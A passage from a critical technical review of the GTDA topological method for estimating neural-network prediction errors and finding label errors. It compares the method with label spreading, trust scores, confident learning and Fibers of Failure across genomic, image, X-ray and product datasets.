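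For GTDA, they built a neighbour graph from the 5,313 numbers in the same way as for Imagenette. The lenses were the two class probabilities and the first two PCA directions. The neighbour graph had some very small isolated pieces, so 338 variants (1.4 per cent) are missing from the Reeb network.

The estimated error had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.66 for model uncertainty. Because there are only two classes, Liu and colleagues could also correct suspicious predictions by flipping them to the other class. They did this when the estimated error was larger than the probability the model gave the prediction. For example, an estimated error of 0.8 would flip a prediction with probability 0.7 but not one with probability 0.9. Flipping raised accuracy from 78 to 86 per cent on the test data and from 87 to 98 per cent on the training data.

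This rule amounts to averaging two classifiers. Let p be the model's probability for its predicted class and q the share of that class among the spread labels. Ignoring a rescaling of the estimated errors to the range from 0 to 1, the estimated error is 1 − q, so the rule flips the prediction when 1 − q > p, which is the same as (p + q)/2 < 0.5. The corrected prediction is therefore the class with the higher average of the model's probability and the label share.

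### What the BRCA1 figures measure

The gain on the training data is no evidence that the method works, because the algorithm is given the training labels. Each training point starts with its own label, and the formula adds this label back with a weight of one half at every step. The entries in a row never add up to more than 1, so a training point's true class always ends up with a share of at least one half. The estimated error is therefore at most 0.5 when the prediction on a training point is correct and at least 0.5 when it is wrong.

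The same problem would affect the AUC if it included training points. Liu and colleagues call 0.90 the "overall" AUC and do not say whether it covers only test variants. If it covers all variants, the reported accuracies imply that only about 30 per cent of the pairs that the AUC compares consist of two test variants. Another 20 per cent consist of two training variants, which the score ranks correctly by construction. The problem would affect the Swiss roll result less because only a tenth of its points are training points.

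The test accuracy is better evidence, although the model was easy to improve. The corrected predictions are "harmful" for 5,492 of the 23,038 variants in the network, or 24 per cent. If the true share is similar, a classifier that always predicts "non-harmful" would be right about 76 per cent of the time. The logistic regression is hardly better, at 78 per cent.

Without the model's probabilities, the spread labels classify roughly 82 per cent of the test variants correctly. This can be estimated from Liu and colleagues' count of 2,031 variants for which the estimated error was off by more than 0.5, meaning that it was below 0.5 for a wrong prediction or above 0.5 for a right one. With two classes, this happens exactly when the spread labels favour the wrong class. It cannot happen to a training variant, for the reason given above, so all 2,031 should be among the network's test variants,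 which number about 11,500.

The labels of a variant's neighbours predict its label better than the logistic regression does (82 against 78 per cent), and the average of the two is better than either (86 per cent). This explains why the estimated error beats model uncertainty so clearly here. The neighbours' labels would add less to a model that already made good use of the information in its embeddings.

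Even the 86 per cent may be too high for new variants. Variants at nearly the same place in the gene tend to have similar embeddings. Liu and colleagues don't say how they split the variants into halves, but if they did it at random, most test variants have close neighbours in the training half.

Some test variants may even have an exact counterpart there. NCBI's *Guide to using files from the ftp site or accessed via e-utilities* explains that ClinVar lists the locations of variants on multiple assemblies, or versions of the human reference genome. ClinVar's summary table contains variants from several assemblies, according to ariel in *ClinVar Summary vs. VCF*, a question on a bioinformatics forum. The label field used for BRCA1 comes from this table, and Liu and colleagues took each DNA sequence from assembly hg19 or hg38, as the record specified.

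The paper's counts suggest that most variants appear twice, once per genome assembly. It lists the number of single-letter changes and of other changes in dozens of components of the Reeb network. These numbers are even in component after component, which would be very unlikely if each variant appeared only once. If such records were split randomly into training and test halves, about half of the test variants would have a copy in the training half with the same label and almost the same embedding. A stricter test would keep both copies in the same half and hold out whole stretches of the gene.

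### The same labels on the original graph

The expanded graph is the original graph with some edges removed, so one could test what the topology adds by spreading the same labels over the original graph, with the same α and number of steps, and comparing the AUCs. Liu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Label spreading is much older than GTDA, and it works well on ordinary graphs. *Combining Label Propagation and Simple Models Out-performs Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2020) uses it in a method called Correct and Smooth. The method starts with a simple classifier and calculates how far its probabilities are from the true labels on the training points. It spreads these errors over the graph and uses the result to correct the other predictions. It then puts the true labels back on the training points and spreads them over the graph together with the corrected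 predictions. Each round of spreading uses nearly the same formula as GTDA, but scales the edges with D⁻¹ᐟ²AD⁻¹ᐟ² instead of D⁻¹A. One variant of the correction step averages over neighbours with D⁻¹A and keeps the known errors fixed.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on four of their nine datasets. Products is a network of products, and the other three are networks of scientific papers. The simple network is a small neural network that doesn't exchange information between linked points. For Correct and Smooth, the table gives the better result from its two variants with that network.

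| Dataset | Simple network | Spread labels alone | Graph convolutional network | Correct and Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 63.4 | 74.8 | 75.6 | 84.2 |
| Cora | 74.1 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 87.4 |
| Arxiv | 71.5 | 68.5 | 71.7 | 72.6 |
| Pubmed | 86.9 | 83.7 | 88.1 | 89.3 |

On Products and Cora, as on BRCA1, the spread labels beat the classifier and the combination beats both. On Arxiv and Pubmed, the classifier beats the spread labels, and the correction adds only one to three percentage points. None of these gains required a Reeb network. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy, not how well errors were ranked, so their results don't show how well the original graph would do on GTDA's test, but they do make it a serious rival to the Reeb network.

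They also tried smoothing the predictions over the graph without using any labels. On Products, this alone raised the simple network's accuracy from 63.4 to 80.3 per cent. This suggests an even simpler warning sign, a prediction that disagrees with the average of its neighbours' predictions. GTDA already calculates such averages when it smooths the lenses.

There is some evidence for removing edges. On BRCA1, Liu and colleagues found that the variants within three edges of each variant came from the same part of the gene more often in the expanded graph than in the original. However, removing edges also leaves fewer variants within that distance, and smaller neighbourhoods tend to be more uniform anyway. It is unclear whether removing edges improves the error estimate.

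### Trust scores and the model's own confidence

Nearby labels can also expose errors without a graph. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed the trust score, which compares two distances:

trust score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class).

Each distance is measured from the new input to the closest training point of that class. An optional step beforehand discards training points in sparse regions. If a photograph predicted to be a dog is at distance 2 from the nearest dog and distance 1 from the nearest cat, its trust score is 0.5. A score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one.

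The trust score beat the model's confidence on five standard datasets of low to moderate dimension, for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. But when Jiang and colleagues tested it on the embeddings of convolutional networks for four image datasets, they found little or no improvement. They describe the result on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, as essentially negative. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the advantage also shrank as the network trained longer and became more accurate.

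The theory behind the trust score shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, a very low score means the classifier probably disagrees with the best possible classifier. But where classes truly overlap, even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, and the trust score isn't guaranteed to find them. GTDA has the same limit, because nearby labels can't show which of two identical-looking inputs belongs to the rarer class.

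*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) trains an additional model that uses the classifier's output and the labels of nearby points to estimate whether a prediction is trustworthy. This model learns from data how to combine the two sources of information, whereas GTDA's flipping rule gives them equal weight.

Model uncertainty is a stronger baseline than the BRCA1 result suggests. Research on failure detection, the task of finding wrong predictions, usually uses its complement, the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the predicted class. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) cites a large 2023 comparison in which this simple score performed best across a wide range of datasets and network architectures. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier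 evaluations that more elaborate scores rarely beat it. The evidence is less clear when the test data differ from the training data. In one benchmark on medical images under such conditions, no score was best in all settings.

*ShiftGuard* (2026) tested a score based on the distance between embeddings. Its classifier sorted images into ten classes with about 92 per cent accuracy but an average confidence of 98 per cent. Although the model was overconfident, its confidence ranked errors better than the distance did. Combining the distance with confidence and another measure of uncertainty gave worse results than confidence alone. This was a single run on one task, and distance is not the same as spread labels, but the result is consistent with the weak performance of trust scores on images.

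*RAT* (2025) reports that the robust radius, roughly the smallest change to the input that changes the prediction, beats the maximum softmax probability at detecting wrong predictions in many benchmarks. The robust radius uses neither a graph nor the labels of neighbours.

No one seems to have tested GTDA on any of these benchmarks. Its two AUC results for wrong predictions come from a graph convolutional network on a flat spiral and a logistic regression on Enformer's outputs. Neither resembles the well-trained image classifiers whose own confidence is hard to beat as a predictor of their errors. The trust score results suggest that GTDA's advantage would be smaller on those classifiers.

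### Seeing the reason for a flag

Liu and colleagues accept that other methods, including Correct and Smooth, can estimate errors about as well or even correct the labels. But they argue that it is hard to explain to people without the relevant background why they should trust such a method, whereas GTDA offers a "map-like justification that can give a rough rationale". A person can zoom in on a flagged prediction, see the training points around it with their true labels, and judge whether the flag makes sense.

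This is a reasonable argument, but it supports the map more than the score. An analyst could calculate the errors with label spreading on the original graph, or another good method, and use them to colour the Reeb network. The flags would then be as accurate as the best available score, and the map would still show their surroundings. The one drawback is that the labels responsible for a flag could lie across an edge that GTDA had removed, so the map wouldn't always show the reason for it.

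Simpler methods can also give reasons. The trust score depends on just two training points, both of which a reviewer can look at. In the example above, these would be the nearest dog and the nearest cat. But the map also shows other suspicious predictions nearby, so a reviewer who finds one mislabelled or confusing photograph can check the rest of its group.

In Purdue University's *The mind's eye of a neural network system*, Gleich recommends the tool for any high-stakes decision by a neural network and for any image prediction task. For images, this advice depends on what people can find by exploring the maps, since neither AUC result for wrong predictions is for an image classifier.

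## Can it find wrong labels in the data?

In the Reeb network of Imagenette, Liu and colleagues found seven photographs of cars labeled "cassette player" in a group of gas pump images. These are label errors, which are different from wrong predictions. A label error in the training data gives the model a wrong example to learn from. In the test data, it can make a correct prediction count as a mistake, or a mistake count as correct.

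### Wrong labels, ambiguous categories and model errors

A region of the map where classes mix may contain label errors, but it can also have other causes, which need different remedies:

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A photograph of a car has the label "cassette player" | Correct the label or remove the photograph |
| Ambiguous category | A wireless access point fits both "Routers" and "Networking Products" | Merge or redefine the categories |
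| Model error | Noisy links lead the model to misclassify a point on the Swiss roll | Improve the model or its inputs |

DTU's *Imperfect and uncertain labels* (2026), a set of summer-school slides, describes a spectrum from labels that everyone would accept to labels that are plainly wrong. Labels in between have alternatives that are equally correct, or at least acceptable. Standard training does not account for this spectrum. If the label is "lion" and the model gives "lion" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is the same whether the other 0.8 goes to "cat" or "apple". GTDA's estimated error has a similar limitation. It depends only on the predicted class's share of the labels spread from nearby training points, so confusing a router with other networking equipment can score as badly as confusing it with a webcam.

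Liu and colleagues check labels by comparing the estimated error with the actual error, which is 1 if the prediction differs from the recorded label and 0 if it matches. They suspect a label is wrong when the two errors differ by more than 0.5.

Suppose an X-ray is labelled "normal", but 70 per cent of the label weight that reaches it from nearby training images is "abnormal". If the model predicts "abnormal", the estimated error is 0.3 and the actual error is 1. If it predicts "normal", the estimated error is 0.7 and the actual error is 0. The gap is 0.7 either way. With two classes, the gap therefore doesn't depend on the model's prediction, apart from any effect of rescaling the estimated errors to the range from 0 to 1. The result is a vote among the neighbours' labels, which the model affects only by shaping the graph.

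This check can separate some model errors from label problems. If the neighbours' labels support the recorded label but not the prediction, the model is probably wrong. If they contradict the recorded label, the label may be wrong, the category may be ambiguous, or the data point may be an unusual example with a correct label. Telling these apart requires looking at the data point or using information from outside the graph.

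### The cars among the cassette players

Imagenette has no class for cars, so no prediction for the seven photographs could be right. Liu and colleagues suspect that the photographs came from advertisements for cars with a cassette player. They probably ended up in the gas pump group because photographs of gas pumps often include cars.

Liu and colleagues found the photographs by browsing. For each pair of linked nodes in the network, they displayed the images in each node that were closest to the other node. They removed the backgrounds to make the objects easier to see. They then opened a few nodes in different parts of the gas pump group and looked through all the images in them.

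To test whether the find was stable, they retrained the classifier 100 times and built a new network each time. They counted the problem as detectable if the network met three criteria:

- All or most of the seven images are in the same component.
- Some of their neighbours belong to a different class.
- The paths between the seven images are short.

All 100 networks met the criteria. All seven images qualified in 74 of them, six in 22, five in 2 and four in 2. The longest path between two qualifying images had two steps in most networks and never more than four. The models misclassified only 1.3 of the seven images on average, so someone who reviewed only the wrong predictions would have missed most of the seven.

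The 100 networks are not fully independent, because Liu and colleagues retrained only the classifier's last layer, and the embeddings come from an earlier one. Unless something else changed between runs, every run had the same embeddings and neighbour graph, and only the class probabilities varied. The test therefore shows that the group persists under small changes in the lenses, but not that a network trained from scratch would group the cars in the same way.

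Liu and colleagues also set the criteria after they had found the seven images, and they left "most" and "short" loose enough for four of the seven to count as a success. As a control, they drew seven random images from each component of one network and found no group that met the criteria in 10,000 trials. But random images from a component are rarely close together, whether or not their labels are right. A more informative control would take tight groups of similar photographs with correct labels, such as cassette players on car dashboards, and count how many meet the criteria. Without that count, it is unclear how many false alarms the search would produce.

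Still, the example shows an advantage of a map over an automatic vote. The seven photographs are close to one another and have the same wrong label, so in a vote among neighbours each one counts in favour of the others' label. A person who sees cars labelled "cassette player" in the middle of a gas pump group can notice the mistake.

### Comparison with influence functions

Liu and colleagues compared GTDA with influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. An influence function estimates how the model's loss on a test example would change if a training example had slightly more weight in training. For a training example z and a test example t, the estimate is

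−∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that more weight on z would make the model worse on t. One can also calculate the influence of a training example on its own loss. This self-influence tends to be large for a label error, because few other examples teach the model to give the same answer.

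H is far too large to invert directly for a deep network, and even approximations take time. When Liu and colleagues ran an existing implementation on the 12,894 training images of Imagenette, it took almost four hours, compared with about one minute for GTDA. They also displayed the 30 "cassette player" images that each method ranked most suspicious. The two lists overlapped, and both contained images that looked confusing. Liu and colleagues did not count the wrong labels in each list, so the comparison does not show which method is more accurate.

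For this ranking, they sorted the training images by estimated error, which is a poor way to find wrong labels that the model has learned. Each training image's own label carries at least half the weight in its estimated error, so every misclassified training image ranks at least as high as every correctly classified one. If a car is labeled "cassette player" and the model classifies it as one, it counts as correct and falls into the lower part of the list. Leaving out an image's own label when estimating its error would solve this problem.

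Influence functions have also improved since 2017. In *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025), a newer version detected wrong labels better than Koh and Liang's method and several of its successors at every noise level tested.

### Chest X-rays that radiologists relabelled

The chest X-ray study is the best test of GTDA on wrong labels, because radiologists had checked some of the labels independently. The X-rays come from 30,805 patients. The dataset's creators obtained the labels for 14 diseases by text mining the radiologists' reports, which is bound to produce errors. Each patient's images are either all in the test set or all outside it, so a test image cannot neighbour a training image of the same patient.

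The model was CheXNet, a 121-layer network that scores each disease. Liu and colleagues reduced its scores to a single probability that the X-ray is abnormal. Several experienced radiologists had labelled a selected set of 810 test images. According to their labels, 222 of the original labels (27 per cent) were wrong about whether the X-ray was normal.

GTDA flagged 265 of the 810 images, and 138 of these flags were correct according to the radiologists' labels. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, was therefore 0.52. Its recall, the share of wrong labels that it flags, was 0.62. A random selection of 265 images would contain about 73 wrong labels, so reviewing the flagged images would find nearly twice as many. But GTDA missed 84 wrong labels, about one in seven of the 545 images it did not flag.

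Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with one component in which it did much better than in the rest. The table compares that component with the others.

| Components | Relabelled images | Wrong labels | Flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The illustrated component | 53 | 18 | 17 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 23 others with three or more wrong labels | 195 | 81 | 87 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Components with two wrong labels | 135 | 56 | 50 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
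| Components with one wrong label | 219 | 67 | 78 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Components with no wrong labels | 208 | 0 | 33 | 0 | none to find |
| All | 810 | 222 | 265 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The illustrated component has 18 wrong labels, and no other component has more than five. An analyst could not have known this before seeing the radiologists' labels. Choosing a component with many wrong labels also makes false alarms look less common, because a flag is more likely to be correct there. In the components without wrong labels, all 33 flags are false. Without the illustrated component, precision falls to 0.50 and recall to about 0.6.

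Liu and colleagues also ranked the images by the size of the gap between estimated and actual error. This ranking had an AUC of 0.75 for telling wrong labels from correct ones. Ranking by self-confidence, the probability the model gives to the recorded label, had an AUC of 0.60.

The quality of this baseline depends on how they converted the 14 disease scores. They took the highest score for each X-ray and rescaled it so that the best threshold for telling normal from abnormal became 0.5. The result is not necessarily a good probability. If it is systematically too low, for example, correctly labelled abnormal X-rays can look more suspicious than mislabelled normal ones. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that models detect wrong labels better after calibration, which adjusts their probabilities to match the actual frequencies. Calibration might therefore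 have narrowed the gap.

As with wrong predictions, Liu and colleagues did not repeat the check on the original graph, so it is unclear whether splitting the graph helps. Neither a vote among neighbours nor self-confidence is likely to reveal an error that text mining made consistently. If text mining missed the same mild disease in hundreds of similar X-rays, the neighbours would have the same wrong label, and the model would have learned to predict that label.

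### Overlapping categories on Amazon

The products in the Amazon network belong to ten categories of computer equipment. Liu and colleagues trained a graph convolutional network on this network and the text of the reviews, using labels for 10 per cent of the products and another 10 per cent for validation. The Reeb network showed many estimated errors where "Routers" mix with "Networking Products", and where "Data Storage" mixes with "Computer Components".

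Judging by a check of the products in these regions, the reason seems to be that the categories overlap. The products between "Routers" and "Networking Products" include wireless access points, repeaters and modems. Internal hard drives store data but are also computer components, and network adapters can count as networking products or as computer components. None of these labels is as clearly wrong as "cassette player" for a car, and moving individual products from one category to the other would not make the boundary clearer.

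The way Liu and colleagues assigned the labels probably contributed to the overlap. They went through each product's list of Amazon categories from the most general to the most specific and used the first that matched one of the ten labels. A router is therefore labeled "Networking Products" if that category comes before "Routers" in its list, while a similar router whose list leaves out the general category is labeled "Routers". No model could reliably tell such products apart based on what they are.

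Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPRGNN, a newer graph neural network, and found the same overlaps. They also broke some components down by Amazon's finer subcategories, which the model had not seen:

| Component | Common subcategories |
|---|---|
| "Routers", many estimated errors | Modems and wireless access points from "Networking Products" |
| "Networking Products", few estimated errors | Network adapters and hubs |
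| "Data Storage", many estimated errors | Internal drives, some network-attached storage |
| "Data Storage", few estimated errors | External drives |

GPRGNN also mixed up the same categories on the original version of the dataset, which other researchers had built. The labelling rule in the new version is therefore not the only cause of the overlap.

Liu and colleagues conclude that better algorithms are unlikely to bring large improvements unless the labels change. The subcategories are stronger evidence for this than the second model. Even if the categories were clear, two networks trained on the same reviews and purchases could fail in the same way because the inputs lack some information. The subcategories show that the errors are concentrated in products that fit two categories. But nobody relabelled a sample of products, so the study doesn't show how many of the errors come from ambiguity.

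A confusion matrix would also have shown that the model confuses routers with networking products, but it would not have separated internal from external drives, because both have the label "Data Storage". An analyst could tabulate the errors by subcategory without a graph, but only if subcategories exist and the analyst thinks to use them.

### Uncertain labels in the BRCA1 data

In the BRCA1 study, Liu and colleagues investigated the 2,031 variants for which the estimated error was off by more than 0.5. In the examples they checked, either the variant or a nearby training variant had insignificant or conflicting results in ClinVar. They concluded that the estimates were often wrong because the labels were unreliable.

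To test this across the whole network, the researchers counted the nodes that contain at least one variant with insignificant or conflicting results. The 2,031 variants lie in 771 nodes, and 662 of these contain such a variant. The preprint gives the proportion as 81 per cent, but 662 out of 771 is 86 per cent.

This figure means little without the share for all nodes, which the preprint doesn't give. A node contains several variants, so even a fairly rare kind of label will turn up in most nodes. Suppose each node contains ten different variants, and 18 per cent of all variants have insignificant or conflicting results. If these were spread at random, the chance that a node contains at least one would be 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86 per cent, which matches the reported result. A better test would compare individual variants to see whether insignificant or conflicting results are more common among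 the 2,031 than among the rest.

However, the labels have a known weakness. A variant is labeled "non-harmful" if no current record lists it as harmful, and Liu and colleagues also put variants with ClinVar's value for no clinical significance in this class. The class therefore mixes variants that experts consider harmless with variants whose effect is unknown. If a variant of unknown effect is surrounded by harmful ones, GTDA will flag its label. The flag is reasonable, because nobody knows whether the variant is harmless. But it is weak evidence that the variant is harmful, since the embeddings largely reflect a variant's position in the gene.

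### Confident learning and later methods

Self-confidence is only one ingredient of confident learning, a widely used method for finding label errors. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, describe how it works:

1. Split the data into several parts, and predict each part with a model trained on the others. No model then predicts an example whose label it has seen.
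2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all examples with that label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Count an example towards a class if its probability for that class exceeds the threshold. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable one.
4. Use the counts to estimate how many examples of each class have the label of another, and flag about that many of the most suspicious examples.

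Suppose photographs labelled "dog" have an average "dog" probability of 0.8, and photographs labelled "cat" have an average "cat" probability of 0.6. These averages are the thresholds for each class. If a photograph labelled "dog" gets 0.65 for "cat" and 0.35 for "dog", it counts as a probable cat with the wrong label, because 0.65 exceeds the "cat" threshold of 0.6. A photograph labelled "cat" that gets 0.65 for "dog" does not count as a probable dog, because 0.65 is below the "dog" threshold of 0.8. Self-confidence alone would give both photographs a score of 0.35.

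Other methods follow the model during training, because networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. The area under the margin (AUM) is the score of the recorded class minus the highest score among the other classes, averaged over all rounds of training. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) explains that AUM derives its cut-off between good and bad labels from the data, using the 99th percentile of the values for a special set of threshold samples tracked during training. GTDA's cut-off is fixed in advance at 0.5.

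Pickler and colleagues compared many methods for finding wrong labels, using images and tables with artificial and real label errors. No method was best everywhere. The most reliable one averaged the model's probabilities over all rounds of training and compared the result for the recorded class with that for the most probable other class. Predicting each example with a model not trained on it consistently helped only confident learning.

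The benchmark's main measure is the share of wrong labels that would remain if an expert checked as many examples as there are wrong labels. In the X-ray study, GTDA flagged 265 images, somewhat more than the 222 wrong labels, and an expert who checked them all would have left 38 per cent of the wrong labels in place. The benchmark leaves out methods based on neighbours in an embedding space, so it doesn't show how a method like GTDA would rank.

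The method closest to GTDA in this field is *Neural Relation Graph* (Kim, Yun and Song, 2023), which uses the relations between data points in the embedding space to find both label errors and outliers. It also includes a tool that displays the context of a chosen data point. Kim and colleagues tested it on images, speech and text, including all of ImageNet, whereas GTDA's only scored test against expert labels is on 810 X-rays. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same data.

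### When the model has already learned the wrong labels

Wrong labels are harder to find once a model has memorised them. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers until they predicted nearly all the wrong labels, then tested several scores on the same images. The table shows the mean AUC over 22 combinations of model and label errors.

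| Score | What it uses | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Label-swap audit | Pattern of each image's gradient | 0.949 |
| TracIn | Self-influence at several points in training | 0.935 |
| Feature margin | Similarity of the embedding to class averages | 0.888 |
| Loss | Probability of the recorded label | 0.838 |
| Self-influence | Influence of an image on its own loss | 0.827 |
| Neighbour vote | Labels of the ten nearest embeddings | 0.733 |

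Li and colleagues developed the label-swap audit. An image's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's weights. Memorising a label shrinks the gradient but preserves much of its pattern, so the audit uses only the pattern. It compares the pattern under the recorded label with the average pattern for that class, then repeats this for the most similar other class. It flags the image if the other class fits better.

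The neighbour vote did worst of all, which matters for GTDA because both rely on nearby labels. In one experiment, 39.4 per cent of the labels in a set of small photographs were wrong. After two rounds of training, 45.0 per cent of the images had a different label from most of their neighbours. After 40 rounds, only 9.0 per cent did. Training had moved the images with wrong labels closer to other images with the same label, so their labels no longer differed from those of most neighbours.

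The X-ray study avoided this problem because all 810 images were test images, so the model had not learned their labels. Its results may therefore overstate how well the method finds wrong labels in training data. Li and colleagues' findings suggest building the neighbour graph from a version of the model saved early in training. Embeddings from an earlier layer might also help, since memorisation changed these less than the final embeddings.

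Confident learning avoids memorisation by training additional models. On the 11 combinations where Li and colleagues tested it, its AUC was 0.969 and the audit's was 0.958, which was not a statistically significant difference. Training the four additional models took about 23 minutes, while the audit of 5,000 images took 14 seconds. GTDA's speed advantage over influence functions is therefore no longer unusual.

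Wrong labels are hard to find when the classes are similar, even with the audit. In a dataset with 100 classes, it found 54 per cent of the wrong labels when the true class belonged to a different broad group, such as a vehicle labelled as an animal, but only 28 per cent when both classes belonged to the same group. In a dataset of 1,000 plant and animal species, it found 97 per cent of the labels that Li and colleagues had changed to a random species and 49 per cent of those changed to a related one. Routers and networking products are also similar classes. A map showing which subcategories mix may be more useful for them than a list of individual flags, because the analyst has to decide what the categories should mean.

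## Can it sort a model's errors into kinds?

A model's wrong predictions may come from several problems, such as snow in some photographs and blur in others. *Fibres of Failure* (Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2018) uses Mapper to look for such kinds of error, called failure modes. This method needs the true class of every data point it analyses, whereas GTDA needs only training labels to estimate error.

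### Mapper with the error as a lens

A fibre is another name for a level set, and the function here is the model's error. The method has five steps:

1. Run Mapper with the prediction error as one of the lenses. For a classifier, the probability of the true class can serve as the error measure, since a low probability means a large error.
2. Divide the graph into groups of well-connected nodes with similar errors.
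3. Keep the groups in which the model fails too often.
4. For each of these failure groups, train a simple classifier to tell its members from all other data points.
5. If one of these classifiers recognises a new input, replace the model's prediction with the true class of that failure group.

The last two steps add a correction layer on top of the model and leave the model unchanged. Suppose a failure group consists of 5s that the network misclassifies as 8s. If a new image resembles them, the layer changes the prediction from 8 to 5. This corrects the mistake if the image is a 5, but introduces an error if it is an 8 that looks similar.

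Carlsson and colleagues point out that the error lens guarantees that the errors within each group are similar. This similarity is therefore not evidence that the errors have a common cause. That evidence has to come from the other data that Mapper uses to form the clusters.

### Noisy handwritten digits

The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Carlsson and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 60,000 clean images, and it classified 99.05 per cent of 10,000 clean test images correctly. When they flipped 25 per cent of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 40.45 per cent.

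They mixed the clean and noisy test images and split the 20,000 images into five parts. They then built a graph from four parts and tested the correction layer on the fifth, repeating this so that each part served as the test set once. Mapper clustered the images by 9,472 activations, the outputs of individual neurons in three late layers of the network. It used four lenses:

- the first principal component
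- the probability of the predicted digit
- the probability of the true digit
- the true digit itself

The last lens keeps different digits apart, so that each group has one true digit to use as a correction.

To find the groups, the software gave more weight to edges between nodes with similar errors and merged the nodes step by step into a tree. It then used modularity to choose how to divide the graph. Modularity is a score that is high when groups have more internal edges than expected by chance. Carlsson and colleagues kept every group with at least 15 images and an accuracy below 99.05 per cent. This rule is lenient, because a single mistake qualifies any group of 15 to 105 images.

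Four of the five graphs had 41 failure groups, and the fifth had 37. On average, these groups contained 4,937 of the 16,000 images, and only about ten of those were clean. The table shows percentage accuracy with three types of classifier in the correction layer. The fresh noisy images are new noisy versions of the 10,000 test digits.

| Model | Held-out fifth, about half clean | Fresh noisy images |
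|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 69.40 | 41.14 |
| With logistic regression | 75.45 | 59.57 |
| With linear support vector machines | 75.83 | 60.47 |
| With naive Bayes | 73.33 | 48.34 |

The gain of 19 percentage points on fresh noisy images is probably too optimistic, because the correction layer had already learned from other noisy versions of most of the same digits. The held-out fifth is a fairer test, since the training data contained at most a clean version of each noisy image in it. The linear support vector machines gained 6.4 points there, which corresponds to about 13 points on the noisy half because they left almost all clean images alone.

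Logistic regression showed a similar gap, gaining about 12 points on held-out noisy images and 18 on fresh ones. Naive Bayes, which is less able to memorise individual images, gained about 8 and 7 points. This suggests that the two linear methods partly recognised digits they had seen before.

### Three groups of misread 5s

Carlsson and colleagues compared three failure groups of the digit 5 with a group of 5s that the network classified correctly. They looked for neurons whose activations differed most between the groups, and drew saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a neuron. A blank map means the neuron was inactive. From these maps, they judged that neurons 24 and 81 respond to features of a 5, and that others respond to features of a 3 or an 8.

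| Group | Predictions | Neuron 24 inactive | Neuron 81 inactive | A neuron for 8 inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Mostly 8, with some probability for 5 | 36% | 61% | 8% |
| 40 | Mostly 8, often some probability for 2 or 3 | 82% | 92% | 18% |
| 47 | Mostly 8, less often some for 2 or 3 | 71% | 84% | 4% |

The maps suggest that noise sometimes closes the open loops of a 5, which activates neurons for an 8, while the neurons for a 5 often stay inactive. But this description fits all three groups, which differ most clearly in the probability the network gives the true digit. Since that probability is a lens, Mapper would separate the images by it even if all the errors had the same cause.

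Carlsson and colleagues used only one kind of noise, so nearly all the errors in the failure groups had the same basic cause. The experiment can't show whether the method separates errors with different causes. A better test would apply several known distortions, such as blur, pixel flips and rotation, and check whether the errors from each distortion fall into their own groups.

### Retraining as the fair comparison

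The correction layer is trained on thousands of noisy images labeled with their true digits. Anyone who has these images could also use them to retrain the network. Carlsson and colleagues don't compare the correction layer with retraining, and say they don't intend to modify the network.

They do cite Zhou, Song and Cheung, who tried retraining in *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017). On MNIST, the error rate fell greatly whether they trained a network from scratch on distorted images or adjusted an existing one. On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues adjusted the first three layers of AlexNet with 50,000 images. Its error rate fell from 53.1 to 47.7 per cent on distorted images and stayed at 42.9 per cent on clean ones. They used blur and milder noise, not pixel flips, so their results aren't directly comparable with the correction layer's.

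A second comparison, also missing, would show what Mapper contributes. One could train a single linear classifier to predict the digit from the same activations and noisy images, without failure groups. If this classifier did as well as the correction layer, the gain would come from the labelled noisy images, not from sorting the errors into kinds.

A correction layer could still be useful when retraining is too expensive or the model's owner doesn't allow it. But this version needs access to the network's internal activations, so it would not work with a model that returns only its predictions.

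### Energy use in a steel furnace

The journal version, *Fibers of Failure* (Carlsson, Vejdemo-Johansson and colleagues, 2020), repeats the digit experiment with logistic regression only, again without retraining the network. It adds an industrial case with data from Outokumpu's stainless steel mill in Avesta, Sweden. A small neural network predicts how much electrical energy an electric arc furnace will use to melt each batch of steel.

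The lenses were the first principal component, the prediction error and the true energy use. The graph contained 9,533 batches, and 82 per cent of them fell into 88 groups of at least 15 batches. Since the network predicts an amount of energy, the correction layer subtracts a group's average error instead of replacing a predicted class. The network overestimated the energy use of one group of 213 batches by an average of 2,350 kilowatt-hours (kWh), and underestimated that of another group of 355 by an average of 2,970 kWh.

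Carlsson and colleagues tested the layer on 2,384 later batches, a test closer to real use than a random split. The predictions explained more of the variation in energy use, with R² rising from 0.50 to 0.56. The standard deviation of the errors fell from 1,988 to 1,867 kWh, but the average error grew slightly, from −70 to −81 kWh. They concede that the improvement is too small to matter in practice. It is about as large as the effect of putting 300 kg less scrap in the furnace, which is within the normal variation of the process.

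Inspecting the groups was more useful. Two of the seven types of raw material were among the variables that best distinguished the four groups Carlsson and colleagues examined from the other batches. The network already received the amounts of these materials as inputs, so it apparently modeled their effect incorrectly. This gives engineers something specific to investigate, although Carlsson and colleagues did not build an improved model to confirm the explanation.

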